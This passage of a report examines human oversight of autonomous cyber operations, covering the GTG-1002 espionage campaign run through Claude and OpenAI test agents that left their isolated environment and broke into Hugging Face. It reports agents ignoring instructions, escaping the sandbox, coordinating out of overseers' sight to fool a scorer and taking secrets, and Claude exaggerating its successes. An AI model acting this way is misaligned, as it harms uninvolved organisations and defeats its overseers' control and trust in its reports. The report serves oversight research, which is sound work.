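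Nobody is therefore at risk of harm in a closed arena, which leaves a human approver with much less to do. The worst result of attacking the wrong opponent is a loss of points. The AI Cyber Challenge went further by giving the machines no opponents, and according to *ATLANTIS* (2025) they had no internet access beyond the approved AI models and the resources needed to build their systems.

Even so, harm sometimes spread within the 2016 arena. One team's attacks broke into a service and then trapped it in an endless loop that used up the processor. This could slow down unrelated services on the same computer, and the cause was hard to identify. Nobody measured how much this changed the scores. In a real network, an attacker who targets one program could similarly disable others on the same computer without intending to or noticing.

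The contests show that software can do technical work alone, but they are poor evidence that it can choose targets responsibly, because the organisers had already chosen the targets.

### Three interfaces on one simulator

To find out what a person's position changes, an experimenter would keep the software and the attack the same and vary only the person's role. A master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the tools for such a comparison. Wettstein (2025), in *Policy and Technical Recommendations for Integrating Autonomy into Military Offensive Cyberspace Operations*, made three interfaces for an autonomous cyber system:

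- a semi-autonomous interface, with a human in the loop
- a supervised interface, with a human on the loop
- a fully autonomous interface, with the human out of the loop.

The system runs in CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym), a simulated computer network in which software agents practise by trial and error. Researchers mostly use it for defence, as in *CAGE Challenge 4*, one of a series of public contests for defensive agents run by TTCP, a research partnership of five countries' defence ministries. Wettstein also tried using language models to explain the system's actions to its operator.

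He presents the interfaces as a proof of concept that one cyber system can run at different levels of autonomy. They provide no evidence that people defend or attack better, or catch more mistakes, in one position than in another. But they make it harder for a military buyer to claim that a system works only without human approval, since the same system can have all three interfaces.

Wettstein argues that interfaces are the central mechanism for oversight and control. To test this, researchers could randomly assign security analysts to the three interfaces, show them all the same intrusion and plant a few harmful suggestions, such as disconnecting a server that a hospital needs. They would compare how many machines each group lost to the intruder and how many harmful actions each group stopped. The fully autonomous group would be the baseline, since its members could not stop any actions.

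### What automation does to the person watching

Psychologists ran experiments of this kind in other fields long before AI agents existed. Endsley and Kiris's *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995) had people make navigation decisions for car journeys with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. The help ranged from none to full automation, and then the system failed. People who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide once they were on their own. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people had kept making some of the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed the difference mainly to a shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers. This is a problem for a human on the loop, who needs time to understand the situation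 before intervening.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, describes an experiment on automation bias. Students watched gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without an aid noticed 97% of those events. The aid also sometimes recommended the wrong action. In most of these cases the students followed it, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were always right.

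A supervisor who waits for an alarm will miss whatever the software fails to report, while an approver is more at risk of accepting a bad recommendation. Moving a person from on the loop to in the loop may therefore replace one error with the other. These results come from students in a simulated cockpit, and security analysts with years of experience may be more suspicious. But analysts also lack a gauge that is always right, which would make a mistaken recommendation harder to recognise.

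Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend "management by consent", in which the operator has to agree to an action, over "management by exception", in which the operator steps in only when something seems wrong. They argue that active involvement keeps people alert, but they exempt situations that leave almost no time to react. They also want automation to warn people of a problem while it can still compensate. In their example, an uncrewed boat with seaweed in its propeller raises its engine power to keep up speed, and the operator should learn of this immediately, before the engine fails.

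They were writing about fast missiles and did not test these proposals. The warning rule would suit cyber defence well. For instance, software could report when it was blocking twice as many addresses as usual. The case for consent is weaker when an operator has to consent hundreds of times a day, because consenting becomes as monotonous as watching a screen.

### Thousands of alerts a day

Companies and governments run security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks and respond to them. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which such teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. It also cites estimates that up to 99% of alerts are false, but gives 80% elsewhere. The share depends on the centre and on what counts as false.

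Suppose five analysts spend eight hours each on those alerts. They have about 32 seconds per alert. If they ignore 67%, they have about 1,480 alerts left and 97 seconds for each. If 99% of the day's alerts are false, about 45 are real, and analysts who choose at random which ones to ignore will miss about 30 of them. Analysts choose better than that, but only by trusting the software's ranking or their own first impression.

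The volume of alerts also makes automation bias more likely, because accepting a recommendation is quicker than checking it. This volume is the best practical argument for letting software handle routine alerts by itself, but only if people spend the time they save on the cases that matter.

Mohsin and colleagues tested an assistant built on ChatGPT in a simulated security centre and report that it improved efficiency and reduced the analysts' workload. An analyst who accepts every suggestion unread also has less work, so a lower workload does not prove better control. A test of control would have to include wrong suggestions and count how many the analysts rejected.

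*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) comes closer to measuring what the person contributes. It followed teams that used AI agents to solve hacking puzzles. Participants who only copied the task into the agent at best matched agents working alone. In a puzzle about recovering hidden data from unfamiliar hardware, a team that added its own knowledge solved all of the first part and got much further than any agent alone. Another team pasted in the task and made no progress.

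The difference between two teams on one puzzle could be due to chance or to the members' skill. The study is also about success in attacking a puzzle, and a person who helps an agent succeed may still fail to restrain it. But the study shows that a person can be formally part of the process and add nothing.

### Is human control one minus autonomy?

Mohsin and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy, from manual work to full autonomy, and match each level to a human role and to the amount of trust it requires. Their framework expresses the relationship between human and machine as

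H = 1 − A,

where A is the software's autonomy and H is human control, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the software's autonomy rises from 0.4 to 0.8, human control falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

The formula is a reasonable way to account for decisions, because if A is the share that software makes alone, people must have a part in the rest. It also gives the right answer for the 2016 final, where the machines made every decision during play. A manager dividing up tasks could use it to check that each one is assigned to a person or to software.

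It does not measure how much control people have. For example, suppose a security centre's software proposes to disconnect 1,920 machines during an eight-hour shift. Sixty of the proposals concern important machines, such as a payroll server, and 20 of those 60 are mistakes.

| | Approver | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Waits for approval of every proposal | Acts after 10 minutes unless vetoed |
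| What the screen shows | An address and a danger score | The owner and use of each machine, with the 60 important ones first |
| Time per case | 15 seconds for each of 1,920 | 8 minutes for each of 60 |
| Serious mistakes stopped | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Human control by the formula, if A is 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

By the formula, the approver has three times as much control as the supervisor but prevents an eighth as many serious mistakes. The last two rows are assumptions, and a careful approver might do better. But the approver has only 15 seconds per case, since 1,920 approvals at that pace fill the entire shift. The supervisor has enough time because somebody decided she could leave the other 1,860 cases to the software, which can reconnect an ordinary laptop within minutes after a mistake.

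The supervisor's position has a weakness too. If the software wrongly lists the payroll server as an ordinary laptop, she will probably never look at it, and she will make the same error as the students whose aid stayed silent. An approver at least sees every case, however briefly. The supervisor's advantage therefore depends on how well the software sorts the cases, and that should be tested separately.

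Autonomy and control can also be low at the same time, which the formula rules out. Wettstein concludes from Stuxnet and another worm, Conficker, that cyber operations so far have had low to medium autonomy. Yet Stuxnet's makers could not stop the sabotage once the worm reached a controller.

The framework by Mohsin and colleagues considers trust, risk and task complexity as well as autonomy. These factors help to decide how much autonomy to allow, but they do not correct the equation, because two centres with the same autonomy can differ in how much time and information their analysts have.

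A better measure would be the share of harmful actions that people stop before they take effect. A centre could estimate this by planting harmful proposals among the real ones, as airport security staff are tested with images of weapons. The centre would also have to count the good actions that people stop, because otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by vetoing everything.

### From simulated networks to real ones

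All these tests took place under conditions that someone had simplified, and the simplifications matter for software and people in different ways.

The 2016 machines could handle only the types of program and flaw in the contest. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, note that the machines' methods did not carry over to varied software and networks. Agents that learn by trial and error in simulators such as CybORG have the same problem. They are good at quick tactical choices, such as changing a firewall rule, but struggle when the network is arranged differently from the one they trained on.

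A simulator may also lack actions that defenders use every day. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) adds three to CybORG: repairing a machine's software, isolating a machine and reconnecting it. An agent trained without the option to isolate a machine cannot have learned when isolation does more harm than the intruder. Human supervisors who train on the same simulator won't have practised stopping that mistake.

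Contests also provide feedback that real networks lack. In 2016 each machine received feedback after a round on whether its services still worked and whether its attacks had succeeded, and the organisers had thousands of tests for each service. On a real network, a broken service may go unnoticed until an employee complains. Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Cyber C2* (2024) that networks are so varied, changeable and fast that they are "largely inscrutable", which limits how far anyone can influence them. If so, a person who performs well with a complete map of a small simulated network may do much worse with the incomplete map available for a real one.

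People's behaviour is even harder to simulate. Participants know that something will happen within the next hour or two, whereas a real analyst may wait for months. Participants also risk nothing by stopping an action, but an analyst who disconnects the payroll server by mistake may have to explain it to the chief executive. Experiments may therefore overestimate how alert people are and how readily they intervene.

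The gap has narrowed for software. The AI Cyber Challenge used real programs, and the competing systems found flaws that nobody had planted. Dotterrer and colleagues add that the most advanced language models can increasingly attack networks of several machines without a special framework, and that one person can deploy an attacking agent with little infrastructure, while a defender has to fit an agent into an existing organisation and test it there. Having evidence only from simulators may therefore hold back careful defenders more than attackers.

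Defenders can gather better evidence in stages. They could first let the software suggest actions on the real network without carrying them out, and compare its suggestions with what analysts decide independently. If the suggestions are good, the software could begin with actions that are easy to reverse, such as isolating a single laptop. The analysts' performance also needs testing at each stage, because they look less closely once a system has been right for six months.

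## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign: human approval at a few points

In 2025, a group of hackers used Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, to spy on organisations. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002. The hackers let an AI agent do most of the work and kept a few decisions for themselves. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and disclosed it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

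Anthropic has "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. It counted roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports up to four.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons for the attribution in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not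 reveal all the evidence. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using the subject to smear China.

Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the attacks. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic wrote that people intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". A campaign here seems to mean the attack on one organisation, since the operators began each one by entering a target.

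### Who decided what

Before the first attack, people had to build a framework, a program that divided each attack into tasks, passed them to Claude and kept track of the results. Klein said building it was the hardest part and took the most human labour. Each attack then went through up to six phases.

| Phase | What the AI did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting | Very little | Which organisation to attack |
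| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the organisation's systems and picked out the valuable ones | Whether to continue after seeing the findings |
| 3. Finding a way in | Looked for flaws, prepared an attack and tested whether it would work | Whether to carry out the break-in |
| 4. Moving through the network | Collected passwords, tried them and chose further machines to enter | Whether to use the passwords, at least on the most sensitive systems |
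| 5. Collecting data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Which data to take and keep |
| 6. Keeping records | Documented what it had found and stolen | Apparently, whether to hand the access to other teams |

People therefore chose the organisations, while the AI chose most of the machines inside them and executed nearly every step. It generally needed a person's approval to move from one phase to the next. Klein said Claude did not start testing a target's defences until someone had reviewed its list of the target's systems. He described the operators' messages at these points as little more than "Yes, continue" or "Don't continue".

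In one example Anthropic gives, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. In another, the AI spent two to six hours getting data out of a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. The operators reviewed the AI's findings and recommendations. They could not have checked the individual steps in that time, since the AI made several requests a second at its busiest.

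Some of the approvals may also have covered less than they seem to. In its overview, Anthropic says people authorised the use of stolen passwords to move through a network. But in its account of that phase, it limits their role to reviewing the passwords and authorising access to "particularly sensitive systems". If the narrower version is right, the AI could enter less sensitive systems without human approval.

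The approval for taking data may have come too late to protect the victim. In the database example, the AI created an account for later access and downloaded the results to a "local system" before anyone approved the final selection. Anthropic does not specify whose system this was. If it belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim's network, and the operator was only deciding what to keep.

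The operators could end an attack by refusing to approve the next phase. Nothing public shows whether they watched between approvals or how quickly they could have halted Claude. Anthropic could also stop Claude, because the operators needed accounts with the company. It banned those accounts as it identified them during a ten-day investigation. However, there is evidence that the group had handed its access to some networks to other teams, which might not have needed Claude to continue spying.

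### Four defensible labels

Dotterrer and colleagues call the campaign "the first documented autonomous cyber attack". This is a reasonable description of how the attack was carried out, because the AI worked out and performed most of the steps without anyone approving each one. It is misleading about the choice of target organisations, which humans made, and Klein said the operation was "not fully automatic".

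The GTG-1002 operators were "in the loop" when they chose which organisation to target and decided to break in, because the AI could not proceed until they had done so. But Anthropic uses the phrase inconsistently. In 2025 it contrasted GTG-1002 with hackers it had caught earlier that year, who were "very much in the loop" because they directed the work throughout. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later hackers as in the loop because they set the targets and reviewed what the AI took. The GTG-1002 operators did both, so they would also count as in the loop under the newer usage.

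"On the loop" best fits Anthropic's description of the operators as having "strategic supervisory roles". It applies to the steps within a phase only if somebody was watching and could intervene in time. Operators who gave a few minutes of attention to several hours of work were probably out of the loop for most of those steps, though they could still prevent the next phase from starting.

The US House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) uses the phrase "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in a headline. The phrase is hard to dispute, but it doesn't specify which part was autonomous.

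### Checking results

Claude often exaggerated its success. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, which slowed them down. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the exaggeration was "what required the human review".

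Approving an action means deciding whether it should happen, which is a different job from checking whether the software's report is true. Suppose an AI agent reports that it has the password to a ministry's mail server and needs approval to use it. A senior officer can decide whether the ministry is an acceptable target without knowing anything about mail servers, and a technician can test the password without having any say over the target. If one person has five minutes for both jobs, they may do neither properly.

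Human approval may not prevent mistakes if nobody checks the agent's findings. If the agent wrongly reports that a server belongs to the ministry, the officer may approve an attack on an unrelated company. GTG-1002's operators were exposed to this kind of error because they relied on findings that Claude itself had written up.

The attackers also checked results for their own benefit, to find out whether a password worked. Nothing suggests that they were checking for harm to anyone. If attackers review results only because the software is unreliable, better software will give them a reason to stop reviewing them.

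Some attackers have already begun to delegate this work. In spring 2026 Anthropic observed a hacktivist, GTG-50029, who attacked European political parties and media. The hacktivist's framework used AI sub-agents that, among other tasks, vetted findings from different AI models. Software can easily test whether a password works, but judging whether a document is secret or valuable is harder. That may be why people in the 2026 cases were still heavily involved in reviewing results.

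### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Almost everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and many security researchers were sceptical of its report. Some called it "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

Their main complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as the tools or computers the attackers used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish these so that other defenders can look for the same attack. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont saw "nothing in the report" that defenders could act on, and said existing products already detect the techniques it describes. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant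 who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners. This helps the partners defend themselves, but it doesn't let the public verify the account. Anthropic's 2026 report does include indicators for several later groups.

A full list of indicators might show that an intruder entered a company from a certain computer, but it would not show whether a person had approved the entry. To establish who decided what, outsiders would need a timed record of the operators' messages and Claude's actions. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for similar details, including prompts, failures and how often people had to intervene.

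Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, and it used the report to recommend AI for cyber defence. A month before the disclosure, the White House adviser David Sacks had accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. But it was also embarrassing for Anthropic to admit that hackers had used its product to break into companies and government agencies, and Easterly gave it credit for disclosing the attacks. The embarrassment makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the campaign, but it is weaker evidence that the company didn't exaggerate how autonomous the AI was.

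The figure of 80 to 90% is probably the least reliable part of the account. Anthropic inferred the AI's share from the speed, number and pattern of requests, without explaining how it counted a unit of work. The result depends heavily on the unit:

- By time, people did between about 1% and 14% of the work in the two examples above, depending on which ends of the ranges one combines.
- By number of commands, their share would probably be even smaller.
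- With the building of the framework included, it could be much larger.

Anthropic also sees only what happens in Claude, so it would miss an operator testing a password by hand or discussing targets with colleagues. It corrected another figure a day after publication, from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

Independent researchers had found AI agents relatively ineffective at automating attacks. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's account, since the group broke into only a few of its roughly 30 targets, after a lot of human preparation. Anthropic's description of the approvals is more credible than its percentage for the AI's share of the work, because critics suspected the company of exaggerating the campaign's autonomy, and the approvals make it look less autonomous.

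### What later attackers kept for themselves

Anthropic's 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. The evidence comes from the same company as the 2025 account, so it does not independently support that account. The individual cases also vary more than the conclusion suggests.

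A Russian-speaking espionage group, GTG-20006, had a person make each targeting decision, but it ran scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no human involved. One targeting decision could therefore lead to repeated thefts that nobody approved separately.

The Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 delegated part of its targeting to software, which used the findings from each round of reconnaissance to add targets for the next. The group also had 13 agents that downloaded material from websites on a schedule, without a human in the loop. Much of this material was public, so requiring human approval for each download would have protected very little.

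Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective often gave the AI only a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of organisations. Many of them did not understand the networks they were attacking. After breaking into one software provider, a member of this group obtained login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A person set the objective but could hardly have made an informed decision about each company.

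More human involvement did not make the attacks less harmful. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. An attacker in the loop can prevent mistakes that would hurt the operation but has no reason to protect the victim.

### Responsibility for steps nobody saw

A GTG-1002 operator is responsible for the break-in even if he made only a few decisions and never saw most of what the AI did. Someone who orders a burglary is likewise responsible for it without knowing which window the burglar will use. The operator chose the organisation, wanted its data and approved the break-in, and the thousands of steps in between served a purpose he had set.

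The operators would be responsible for the attack even if they had approved nothing while it was under way. Stuxnet's makers approved nothing once the worm was inside the plant, but they were still responsible for the sabotage. Approvals mainly make responsibility easier to prove. An operator who read a summary of a planned break-in and answered "Yes, continue" knew what the software was about to do and could have prevented it.

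Holding a state responsible also requires connecting the operator to the state. *State responsibility*, from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, sets out the main ways to do this. The conduct of a state organ, such as an intelligence agency, counts as the state's own. So does the conduct of private hackers if they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or effective control. Kubo Mačák, a scholar of international law, argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards, so meeting any one would be enough.

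Anthropic's term "state-sponsored" leaves open which of these applies. If the operators were intelligence officers, their state would be responsible for what they did with Claude, including the steps nobody saw, and generally even if they had exceeded their orders. If they were contractors, a ministry's instruction to copy a certain company's files would probably be enough to make the state responsible, even if no official approved any step of the attack. Merely buying data that the contractors had stolen on their own initiative probably would not be enough. The number of times the operators approved Claude's steps makes little difference to the state's responsibility, because it doesn't show how much control the state had over the operators.

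Marques (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* that a state that deploys an AI system assumes responsibility for the reasonably foreseeable consequences, even if it did not intend them. These include harm from predictable behaviour that the state failed to test for or supervise. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation by an adversary might break the chain of causation. On this view, it would not help the operators to say that Claude had entered the wrong company's server by mistake, because they had seen it report false results and could expect more errors. Marques presents this standard as where the law may be heading, and it is harder to apply when an agent acts outside its assignment.

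When a state is responsible for an operation, the operation is unlawful only if it also breaches one of the state's international obligations. States disagree about whether entering a foreign computer to copy data does so.

A company's finding cannot settle the legal question either. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), by a group of Chinese and European experts, distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution. Only legal attribution can establish that a state has committed a wrongful act. Anthropic could ban the accounts without knowing who held them, but a government that wanted to hold China responsible would have to show who the operators were and how they were connected to the Chinese state. The evidence Anthropic has published falls well short of that.

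## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: a target no one assigned

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, whereas the hackers of GTG-1002 had chosen which organisations to attack. OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible only a week after the attack had ended.

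Most of the public evidence comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report, and the other is by three outside researchers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

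OpenAI set the period the researchers were to examine (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The agreed questions also left out OpenAI's safeguards and response. Almost all the evidence about what OpenAI's staff noticed, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI.

### A narrow assignment

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tests. In each test, an agent had to use one specified flaw in one program to retrieve a hidden piece of data (a flag). The instructions prohibited other methods. OpenAI ran the agents in an environment it had designed to isolate them from the internet and each other. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

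This advance authorisation was about as narrow as Stuxnet's. But Stuxnet's limit was written into its code, while the agents were limited by an instruction they could disregard and an isolated environment they managed to leave.

Many of the tests were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%, while the tests' creators estimated that 30–40% were impossible. Agents given the unsolved tests seem to have done most of the searching for another way, since 93% of the tests that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be persistent.

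### How Hugging Face became the target

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

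No single agent decided to attack Hugging Face. On 9 July, one agent noticed a restricted dataset on the company's site that might contain useful information and asked the others for a login. Another agent found working logins on 10 July. Early the next morning it got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal data, and hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in. That afternoon an agent first ran its own commands on the company's servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several.

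Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Investigators disagree about the motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Among the 100 agents they examined from those that joined during the busiest hour, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so the two accounts overlap a lot. The counts are approximate because the researchers had too many records to read and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to classify them.

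The agents were also wrong about the scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face largely to get around this check, which OpenAI did not run.

The agents understood their assignment. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's systems. Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A third carried on but avoided restarting or deleting the company's machines. Such reservations rarely changed what the agents did, so clearer instructions alone would probably not have prevented the attack.

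### Vetoes without people

The agents developed their own system of supervision. They assigned each other tasks, named an "owner" for shared resources, and posted messages such as HOLD and VETO. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

The system sometimes worked. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, recognised that this could be manipulative, and asked the others for consent or a veto. The agents did not go through with the plan. Another time, an agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. None replied in time, and the agent went ahead.

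The five decisions show that people were out of the loop for the whole operation. Every approver and supervisor was another agent, and nearly all of these agents were working toward the attack's success. Someone who read only these messages might still have thought that the operation was under careful control.

| Decision | Who or what made it | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | OpenAI's staff set the tests, and the agents added the aim of fooling the scorer | In the loop for the tests, out of the loop for the added aim |
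| Target | Staff assigned each agent one program, and the agents chose Hugging Face | Out of the loop for Hugging Face |
| Method | The agents found and shared ways in | Out of the loop |
| Execution | The agents ran commands and copied data without asking anybody at OpenAI | Out of the loop |
| Stopping | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July | OpenAI was out of the loop during the attack, despite its authority to stop the agents |

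### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI owned the computers the agents ran on, kept records of what they did and could switch them off, so its staff would nominally have been on the loop. The dates, all from OpenAI's report except for Hugging Face's own disclosure, show why this gave them no control.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training used an earlier message board and reached the internet | An internal team observed some of this around that time |
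| 27 June | Agents probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, staff traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents overloaded a shared service until it failed | Staff found that somebody had gained administrator access, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | They did not know about the attack |
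| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | They learned that an unidentified attacker had struck |
| 17 July | | They contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | They found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files, compared notes with the company and concluded that their agents were probably responsible |

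The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests 8 days and 13 hours later. About 97% of that time passed before the alert. OpenAI then took 5 hours and 34 minutes to decide to stop the tests and begin doing so.

During those hours, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's systems. Stopping every agent the moment the alert arrived would not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack there had ended six days earlier. The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, so it was partly luck that it led investigators to Hugging Face.

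The shutdown continued after 19 July. OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work with the family of research models by 23 July, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

Staff could see the agents' activity without understanding it. On 27 June they noticed agents misusing a shared service and correctly identified the test involved. They could have ended the test but let it continue. In early July they repaired the service, but the managers responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not realise that agents were using a message board, or why it mattered. An internal team at OpenAI had seen such activity in May, but the people who could have acted on that knowledge did not have it.

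Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. This is fair, though hindsight also makes the signals look clearer. In June, staff saw agents misbehaving inside a test of hacking skills and may have thought this was normal for such a test.

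### The victim as the only effective supervisor

Hugging Face noticed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how software that sorts security alerts with a language model connected several signals of the intrusion. The company could not switch the agents off, but it closed the flaws, replaced stolen passwords and rebuilt the affected machines.

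The attack spread over a weekend, and by the end the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private collections of source code. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets that its users download.

To investigate the intrusion, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. OpenAI had switched off such safeguards for the attacking agents. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

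Hugging Face did not strike back. An automatic counterattack of the kind allegedly planned for MonsterMind could easily have hit the wrong party, because the agents worked partly through a server that a third party had rented from a cloud company.

### Three further findings

Like the agents in the Hugging Face case, Anthropic's models went beyond a cyber test in 2026. On 30 July, the company disclosed that they had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A person can set the right target and still lose control of what the agents attack if the test environment does not match the instructions.

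The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about 8% of runs. In one case, an outside maintainer, a volunteer or employee who looks after a piece of shared software, rejected malicious code. The maintainer was in the loop for that action because the code could not enter the software without approval. But the maintainer had no part in the test and was protecting the software, not supervising the agent, so the institute depended on an outsider's careful review to keep the code out.

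OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of the access only after a delay, during which it could not stop its agents or repair the cause. It reported the access later still, and until then the portal's operators had no warning from OpenAI to check their own systems.

Together, these findings make it hard to dismiss the Hugging Face intrusion as something only one developer's unreleased model could do. They do not show how often agents generally choose unassigned targets, because the 8% applies to one set of runs and the companies disclosed incidents, not a representative sample of tests.

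### How much applies to military operations

OpenAI calls the intrusion an outlier that required several unusual conditions at once: impossible tests, models that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. After the incident, the company tested how often a model attacked systems outside its assignment. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product, Codex.

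This gives some reason to expect better behaviour in a carefully prepared military operation. A cyber unit would have to remove the filters against hacking, since hacking would be the agent's job, but it could keep the instructions about staying within bounds, which seem to have contributed to the improvement. It might also run ten agents against one network, and a few operators could watch those ten far more closely than OpenAI's researchers watched tens of thousands in a routine test.

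Impossible tasks are common in real operations, because a defender may repair the flaw an attack relies on or unplug the target. An adversary could also make a task impossible on purpose, whereas ExploitGym's developers included the impossible tests by accident. For example, a navy might disconnect the server an agent was supposed to enter and leave a route open to a civilian port's computers, hoping that a persistent agent would attack the port and embarrass the country that sent it.

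An adversary could also impersonate one of the agents. For most of the attack, any agent could post under any name on the message board, and many followed instructions they found there. The agents began signing some messages cryptographically only on 13 July, after one had accidentally impersonated another. At least one agent then seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. An enemy who gained access to a similar channel might be able to assign the agents a new target without breaking their safeguards.

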